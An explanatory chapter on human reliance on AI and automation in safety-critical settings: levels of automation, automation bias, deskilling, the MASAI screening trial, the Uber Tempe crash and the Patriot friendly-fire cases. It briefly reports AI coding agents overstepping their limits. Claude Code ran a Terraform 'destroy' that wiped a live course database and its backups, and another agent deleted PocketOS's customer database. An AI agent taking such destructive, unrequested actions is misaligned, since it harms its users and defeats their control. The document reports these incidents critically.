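# People who act on AI output, and chatbots as the interface to critical systems

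## Acting on an AI's output and using a chatbot as the interface

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where a mistake can injure someone or cause serious damage. Often the AI produces a result, such as a suggested diagnosis, and a person decides what to do with it. In other cases, people use a chatbot to access information or equipment, and some chatbots also operate the equipment. In both cases, the outcome depends on how good the person and the software each are and on how they divide the work.

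A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists healthcare, aviation, energy and construction among the industries that run them. Its examples of typical users are a radiologist who uses AI to help find tumours in MRI images and a pilot who uses AI to choose a route.

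### Three cases

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant for family doctors in Spain with 13 physicians and 260 consultations, all with simulated patients. The assistant transcribes the conversation as it happens and shows a changing list of possible diagnoses, each with a brief rationale, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctor can use, ignore or override any of it. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

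Patients can consult a chatbot without a doctor involved. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to a figure from its maker, OpenAI, cited in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The article also describes two participants in an Oxford University study who gave a chatbot the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and got advice to go to the emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out and got advice to take aspirin and stay home.

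In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to set up a website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. When the set-up created duplicate resources by mistake, he told the tool to delete them. It also deleted his live course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes each step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The platform was not safety-critical, but a tool with similar access to a hospital's servers could fail in the same way.

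### Two arrangements

The doctor's case can be called an *advisory arrangement*, in which the AI produces a result and a person applies it or declines to. The patient and Grigorev are in an *interface arrangement*, in which a person uses a conversational model to learn about a system or act on it.

The practical difference is what information the person has besides the AI's output. The doctor hears the patient directly and can ask another question if a suggestion looks odd. A person alone with a chatbot may have no other medical opinion to compare with the answer. Grigorev could have checked his servers in the AWS console, but during the clean-up he relied on the agent's reports and opened the console only after the site had gone down.

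A *large language model* (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a model trained on text that answers in ordinary language. A *conversational interface* lets people use a system by exchanging messages in ordinary language. For example, *DriveSafe* (2026), a classification of the risks from in-car assistants, cites Mercedes-Benz and BMW among the manufacturers that are building large models into their voice controls. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as running commands or filling in forms, whereas a chatbot without such access can only suggest them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the customer database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms.

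A product can contain an LLM without serving as an interface. The Spanish doctors' assistant ran on two LLMs, but the doctors never conversed with it and could reach the patient without it.

The arrangements can also occur together. The person with the headache uses the chatbot to get medical knowledge and then has to decide whether to follow its advice, as a doctor would, but without a doctor's training. Grigorev's agent was his interface to the cloud, and each command it proposed was also advice he could have refused. Since the accident, the agent may still help with a plan, but he reviews the plan and runs the commands himself, so the agent's role in every change to the live system is now advisory.

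Researchers who connect LLMs to physical equipment have mostly limited them to giving advice. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of work on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, distinguishes systems in which the LLM recommends and an operator acts from systems in which the LLM issues dangerous commands, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without oversight. The review found no study in which an LLM controlled safety-critical equipment on its own. Software firms have been less cautious. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained after the deletion that the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards.

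### From situation to effect

Both arrangements follow the same five steps: a situation arises, the AI receives a description of it, the AI produces an output, a person makes a decision, and the decision has an effect.

| Step | Advisory arrangement | Interface arrangement | How an error can enter | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A patient is ill | A user has symptoms, or a live system needs a change | The case is unusual, or the facts have changed since anyone recorded them | A direct look, such as an examination or an inventory of the servers |
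| Input | The software receives the consultation, an image or a reading | The user describes the problem or gives an instruction; an agent may also read files | A missing symptom, a vague instruction, an outdated file | A follow-up question; a check that the files are current |
| Output | A diagnosis, a score or an alert | Advice in ordinary language, or a command | Wrong content, wrong urgency, or silence about a real problem | Comparison with independent evidence; automatic limits on commands |
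| Human decision | The professional accepts or rejects the result | The user follows the advice, approves the command or lets it run | The person accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one | A second reviewer; a compulsory pause before anything irreversible |
| Effect | Tests or treatment | A trip to hospital or a night at home; a changed system | The effect differs from what the person intended | Follow-up, monitoring, backups |

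The problem in the headache case was the information the user gave the chatbot. Andrew Bean, one of the Oxford researchers, points out that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention, whereas a layperson using a chatbot has to supply them unprompted. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) isolated the same weakness in a simulation. It gave six models 1,273 medical exam cases in three forms: a single question, an ordinary conversation, and a conversation with a simulated patient whose account was cognitively biased. Each model's accuracy differed by no more than six percentage points between the single question and the ordinary conversation, but all six were markedly less accurate with the biased patient. The models and the illnesses were the same throughout, so the drop came from what the patient told them.

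An error is harder to spot when the output is partly right. KIOS cites a second study in which chatbots often failed to convey enough urgency even when they could identify the illness. In one scenario, a patient had a dangerous complication of diabetes and impending respiratory failure, and the chatbot did not send them to the emergency department.

The Spanish experiment shows how hard it is to measure the effect of an AI's output on a doctor's decision. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and shown on the screen, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations. The software also generated suggestions in the background for consultations without visible assistance. When the leading suggestion was wrong in those consultations, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time, even though the physician had never seen it. A doctor who agrees with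 a wrong output has therefore not necessarily followed it, because doctors and software sometimes make the same mistake independently. The 17-point gap is consistent with doctors following wrong suggestions, but it was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

Grigorev's accident happened in several steps, and he could have stopped it at more than one of them. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. It keeps a record of what exists, called the state file. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and halted the process.

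Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with it, which Grigorev did not notice. Terraform was now working from a record of the live platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the database, the network around it and the automated backups. AWS staff found a surviving copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

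Fortune (2026) traced the root cause of the error to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev puts more weight on his own decision to delegate Terraform commands to the agent, which in his words "removed the last safety layer", and on backups that he had never fully tested. These accounts are compatible, since they describe different causes of the same failure, but each suggests a different remedy.

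Companies can have a stake in whether an incident is blamed on the AI or on the person using it. When the *Financial Times* attributed an AWS interruption in December 2025 to AI, Amazon replied that "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls was the cause, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Its remedies nonetheless included a check on the people involved, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

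### Names for what the person does

*Human in the loop* means that a person must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines it as requiring approval before execution. Grigorev's new procedure meets this definition, but his old one did not because the command ran without waiting for his approval, even though he was at the keyboard and could have intervened.

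*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement. It can lead to an *error of commission*, acting on an automated output that is wrong, or to an *error of omission*, missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives examples from the cockpit. Pilots make an error of commission when they follow an automated checklist and shut down a healthy engine. A pilot makes an error of omission by failing to correct a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter reading did not match the flight plan.

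On this account, automation bias by definition requires contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if there is evidence against it, such as instrument readings that visibly conflict with it. This distinction matters for blame, because it would be odd to call a patient biased for following the wrong aspirin advice when the patient knew of no reason to doubt it.

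*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A nurse who stops comparing a monitor's readings with the patient after a month without problems is complacent if the monitor fails fairly often. Because complacency is a fault in the checking, it can go on for a long time without causing harm. Jovchevski and colleagues think it closely resembles what they call weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence available to them. In the strong form, people see the evidence but follow the machine anyway.

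*Overreliance* is accepting AI output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action rather than a feeling, and give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a security hole. Trust is an attitude, and someone may distrust a system but still have to rely on it.

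Grigorev also made the opposite mistake, *underreliance*, which means ignoring good advice. Claude had recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. Grigorev overrode that advice to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and combining the two exposed the course platform to the later mistake.

*Appropriate reliance* is following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who accepts every output of a highly accurate system will score well without meeting this standard, because that person is merely complying. The test is whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possibilities by comparing a person's decision before and after the advice:

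| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance ("incorrect self-reliance") | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the person and the AI agree from the start, the decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The scheme also needs a recorded first decision. A doctor whose screen shows suggestions throughout the consultation never makes one, so the Spanish team had to compare visible suggestions with hidden ones. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a step-by-step procedure and 20 tested novices, so much of what researchers know comes from conditions unlike a clinic or a control room.

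### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer in 50 cases out of 1,000. If doctors at one clinic catch 40 of those errors and doctors at another catch none, patients at the second clinic face much more risk, even though the software is equally accurate. A third clinic whose doctors reject many of the 950 right answers may do worse than either. The combined error rate of doctors and AI therefore depends on how the doctors respond to right and wrong outputs, as well as on how many of each they receive. The harm also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong, since a few missed emergencies can outweigh many minor errors.

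The accuracy figure usually comes from a test with complete and well-ordered input. Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance on standard tests does not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. One reason is that real input can be incomplete, as when a patient leaves out the decisive symptom.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues that a diagnostic AI supplies an interpretation that enters the doctor's thinking directly, whereas a laboratory analyser supplies a number for the doctor to interpret. Sánchez concludes that evaluators have to measure how the clinician and the system perform together and compare that with the clinician's performance alone.

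The Spanish experiment made such a comparison. With the assistant, the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without it had no reference material, so the gain over ordinary practice may well be smaller. The average improvement may also hide harm in the cases where the assistant's suggestion was wrong.

A count of correct outputs is even less informative for an agent, because one command can undo the value of all the others. Safety then depends on whether someone has to approve that command and whether the damage can be reversed. Grigorev had no approval step, and his data was saved by a copy he did not know existed.

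## How the work is divided and what is left to the person

Grigorev's accident depended partly on whether his agent had to wait for approval before it ran a command. Engineers described many other ways to divide work between a person and a machine long before chatbots existed. Their general term is *automation*. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do.

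### Levels and stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater equipment. In slightly simplified form, the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
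| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few, and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Correcting a bad action afterwards |
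| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Knowing when to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Responding to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5 the computer waits, so an operator who has looked away only delays the work, while at level 6 the computer goes ahead. Grigorev's agent, which announced the "destroy" command and then ran it, worked at about level 6. It now works at level 4, since he runs the commands himself.

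*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, because a single number describes a system poorly if it does several jobs. An autopilot, for example, highly automates action but leaves the choice of destination entirely to the pilot.

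Medical imaging shows why the stage matters. Suppose that an AI gives every mammogram (a breast X-ray) a score for signs of cancer, and that it wrongly gives a low score to a scan containing a tumour. A hospital could use the same software in four ways:

| Use of the AI | Main stage automated | What is left to the radiologist | What the wrong score can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the scans so that suspicious ones come first | Gathering information | Reading every scan and deciding | The radiologist reads this scan later than the others |
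| Marking suspicious areas on the image | Analysing information | Searching the rest of the image, judging the marks and deciding | The radiologist searches an unmarked image less carefully |
| Recommending whether to call the patient back | Choosing, at level 4 | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation | The radiologist accepts a wrong "no" |
| Deciding, and sending the all-clear letter itself | Choosing and acting, at level 7 or above | Reading the scans the AI passes on, and perhaps auditing a sample | Nobody looks at the scan unless an audit happens to include it |

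The boundaries are less clear in practice. The AI's marks on a scan give an interpretation of the image, but they also influence where the radiologist looks, and so how the radiologist gathers information. If the hospital never gets to the scans at the bottom of the list, the AI's sorting determines which scans are read.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose a level of automation by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They therefore accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis if it was reliable, but advised more caution about automating choices where errors are dangerous.

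### Bainbridge's argument

Automation can leave people with a job that nobody could do well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the case for this in a paper of under five pages about industrial plants and cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her argument has seven premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The leftovers include the abnormal conditions that nobody could plan for.
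2. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and putting it right may require unusual actions. The operator needs more skill than usual at that moment, and less other work.
3. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.
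4. Knowledge fades too. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute.
5. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
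6. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.
7. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task.

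The operator of an automated plant must therefore do something that only a person already in control could do. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also warned that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

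Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a plant could fail. A plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down themselves. If they have less time than that, but more than a few seconds, they can gain time with responses they have practised many times on a realistic simulator. A simulator can only reproduce faults that someone has anticipated. To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge also suggested that they control the plant manually for a short period in every shift.

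The argument is mostly reasoning from a few studies, and it applies to some divisions of work more than others. A radiologist who reads every scan with the AI's marks on it gets constant practice, but only at reading marked scans. A radiologist who sees only the scans the AI could not settle is much closer to Bainbridge's operator, working on hard cases with few normal scans for comparison.

### Taking over

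The fifth premise describes what researchers now call *situation awareness*. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A person can do the first without the others. For instance, a pilot may read the altimeter correctly without realising that the aircraft is too low for the hills ahead.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of automation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, until the program failed. Those who had lost situation awareness then took longer to decide for themselves. Volunteers who had more control over the decisions before the failure lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of the loss was the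 change from working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

Drivers need time to resume control even when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when the car requested it. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so a car that allows only the average takeover time will be unsafe with slower drivers. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over.

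Automation can also make people slower to realise that they need to take over. If a pump is losing pressure, an automatic controller can compensate by running it harder, and the readings stay normal until the controller reaches its limit. The operator then takes over a plant in a worse state than if the fault had been visible from the start. For this reason Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

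### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They counted automation as greater if it covered a later stage of the work or had a higher level within a stage. With more automation, people clearly performed better as long as it worked, and their workload fell, though less clearly. But they also had less situation awareness, and they performed worse when the automation failed.

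The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the mammography example, that is the step from marking suspicious areas to recommending whether to call the patient back. The finding supports the 2000 model's caution about automated choices. Wickens worked on both the model and the meta-analysis.

More automation can still be safer overall, despite the trade-off. Suppose a higher level of automation prevents two harmful errors per 1,000 hours of normal running but leads to one extra harmful error in every four failures. It then reduces harmful errors overall as long as there are fewer than eight failures per 1,000 hours. However, this calculation assumes that people handle failures equally well however rare they become. If Bainbridge is right, people would handle rare failures worse.

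Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the trade-off applies to real workplaces. They tested professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected pattern (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. The evidence for the trade-off comes largely from simplified laboratory tasks, whereas control-room crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them. These may protect crews from the trade-off, but one disputed experiment is not enough to show whether they do.

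### Losing skills

Bainbridge's third and fourth premises concern different kinds of skill, and research on pilots suggests that these fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. So a pilot who occasionally lands by hand may still lose these thinking skills while keeping the ability to handle the aircraft.

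In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), examines what happens when doctors work without AI after becoming used to it. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

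The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

| Period and type of examination | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience in working without AI cannot explain the result.

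The drop in detection could still have another cause. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. There is some reason to suspect such a change, since even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced.

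The study also does not separate lost ability from reduced effort. A doctor used to seeing a box on the screen may search less actively on a day without one, and a reminder might correct that. If the doctor has become worse at recognising adenomas, the remedy is practice. Telling the two apart would require following the same doctors for longer and recording how they search.

### A division that worked

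A Swedish trial of breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), shows that handing part of the work to AI can improve the result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI first gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

Scans with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the scores, and marks on suspicious areas in higher-risk scans. For the roughly 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were to call the woman back unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist still read every scan and made the decision.

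Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. The radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the other group. They needed 44% fewer readings, 61,248 instead of 109,692. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% in the other group.

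Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (2026), Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

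Of the four stages, the AI handled gathering and analysing information but left nearly all the choosing to radiologists. It reduced their work by removing the second reading from scans unlikely to show cancer, so at least one radiologist still read every scan. Radiologists also got more practice than Bainbridge's operators, because they went on reading large numbers of ordinary scans. The trial did not test how well they would read without AI after years of using it, and it covered only one AI product in one country's screening programme.

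### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber also cut the number of people in its automated-driving test cars from two to one in autumn 2017. Until then, one person had watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who would record events on a tablet. Uber said that the tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

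On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and this account follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software did all the driving. The operator had to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, note unusual events on the tablet and take control in an emergency. She had completed the route in automated mode 73 times. During the fatal trip, her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone.

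| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Went on looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no collision | Went on looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Went on looking down |
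| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Went on looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control as the operator steered | Began to steer left |

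The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software failed to predict the pedestrian's path for two reasons. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also was not designed to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Once the delay ended, the design allowed hard braking only if braking could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

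The operator could have seen the pedestrian. Nothing blocked her view after the software's first detection, and investigators who visited the site at night found the street lighting sufficient. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement but gave no warning of the danger before the final alert.

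About 19 minutes earlier, the software had signaled that it was handing back control, and she had taken the wheel three seconds later. That was not an emergency, but it shows that she could respond to a clear signal. On the approach to the pedestrian, she got no such signal until a fifth of a second before impact, so avoiding the collision depended on her watching the road continuously, which people do poorly according to Bainbridge's sixth premise.

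Uber had weakened the other protections. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

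The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing cause. It also observed that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber returned to two people in each car, removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking switched on.

### The Patriot missile cases of 2003

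The operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system relied largely on the system itself to know what was in the sky. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, later led a review of the incidents, and his *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the system works.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 6. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is much more traffic and objects are easier to confuse.

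#### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming towards them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing both men aboard.

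The crew's one other piece of evidence was that the aircraft had not identified itself as friendly. Allied aircraft carried a device that did this by answering a coded radio query. The Patriot system sent the query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's device had lost power. The Tornado's navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly, and the cockpit may not have displayed the fault. Patriot could not try a second, unencrypted type of query because the battery had not received the codes for it.

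The crew had little chance of correcting the mistake from other sources. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through another battery's radio and had only a partial picture of the surrounding air traffic. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

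The American investigation gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, attributes the mistaken identification to the aircraft's failed device and says the crew followed existing procedures. The British inquiry also found that the device had failed, but it listed the classification criteria, the training, the missing communications and several other factors too. The broader account is more useful for prevention because any of those factors could contribute to another accident, even if the aircraft's equipment worked.

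#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any missile launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference.

The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile, which had its own seeker for the final approach, searched for a ballistic missile but instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

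The order to get ready removed the only barrier to firing, and from then on the system was at level 6. On standby it had seemed to be at level 5, where it could not fire without a person's order. The officer either did not know that getting ready would change this or forgot it under pressure. His screen showed a missile that did not exist, and Hawley doubts that even the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

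Accounts of the crews' conduct conflict. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not identify them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and maintains that the crews did as the Army had trained them. Without details of the alleged violations, an outsider cannot tell which view is right, but the automatic firing is a design problem either way.

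#### A system set up for a different war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of war, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of misidentification could lead the batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft. The automation had performed well against the missiles, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

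The crews also lacked the skill they needed to question the display. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft. This problem differs somewhat from the one Bainbridge described, because the choice of training caused it as well as the automation. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after Patriot's use in the 1991 Gulf War. A general described the operators' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

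Hawley still thinks automatic firing is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, because people could not authorise each shot quickly enough. He would keep it for such attacks and train crews on difficult cases until they know when to doubt the system. The Army has since added more checks before firing and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. In Hawley's view, training is still too short, and similar errors continued in tests when events did not follow the script.

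Giving people more control does not remove the danger. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the US Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based defence system, as biased towards the human. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

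## Why people accept wrong output and miss failures

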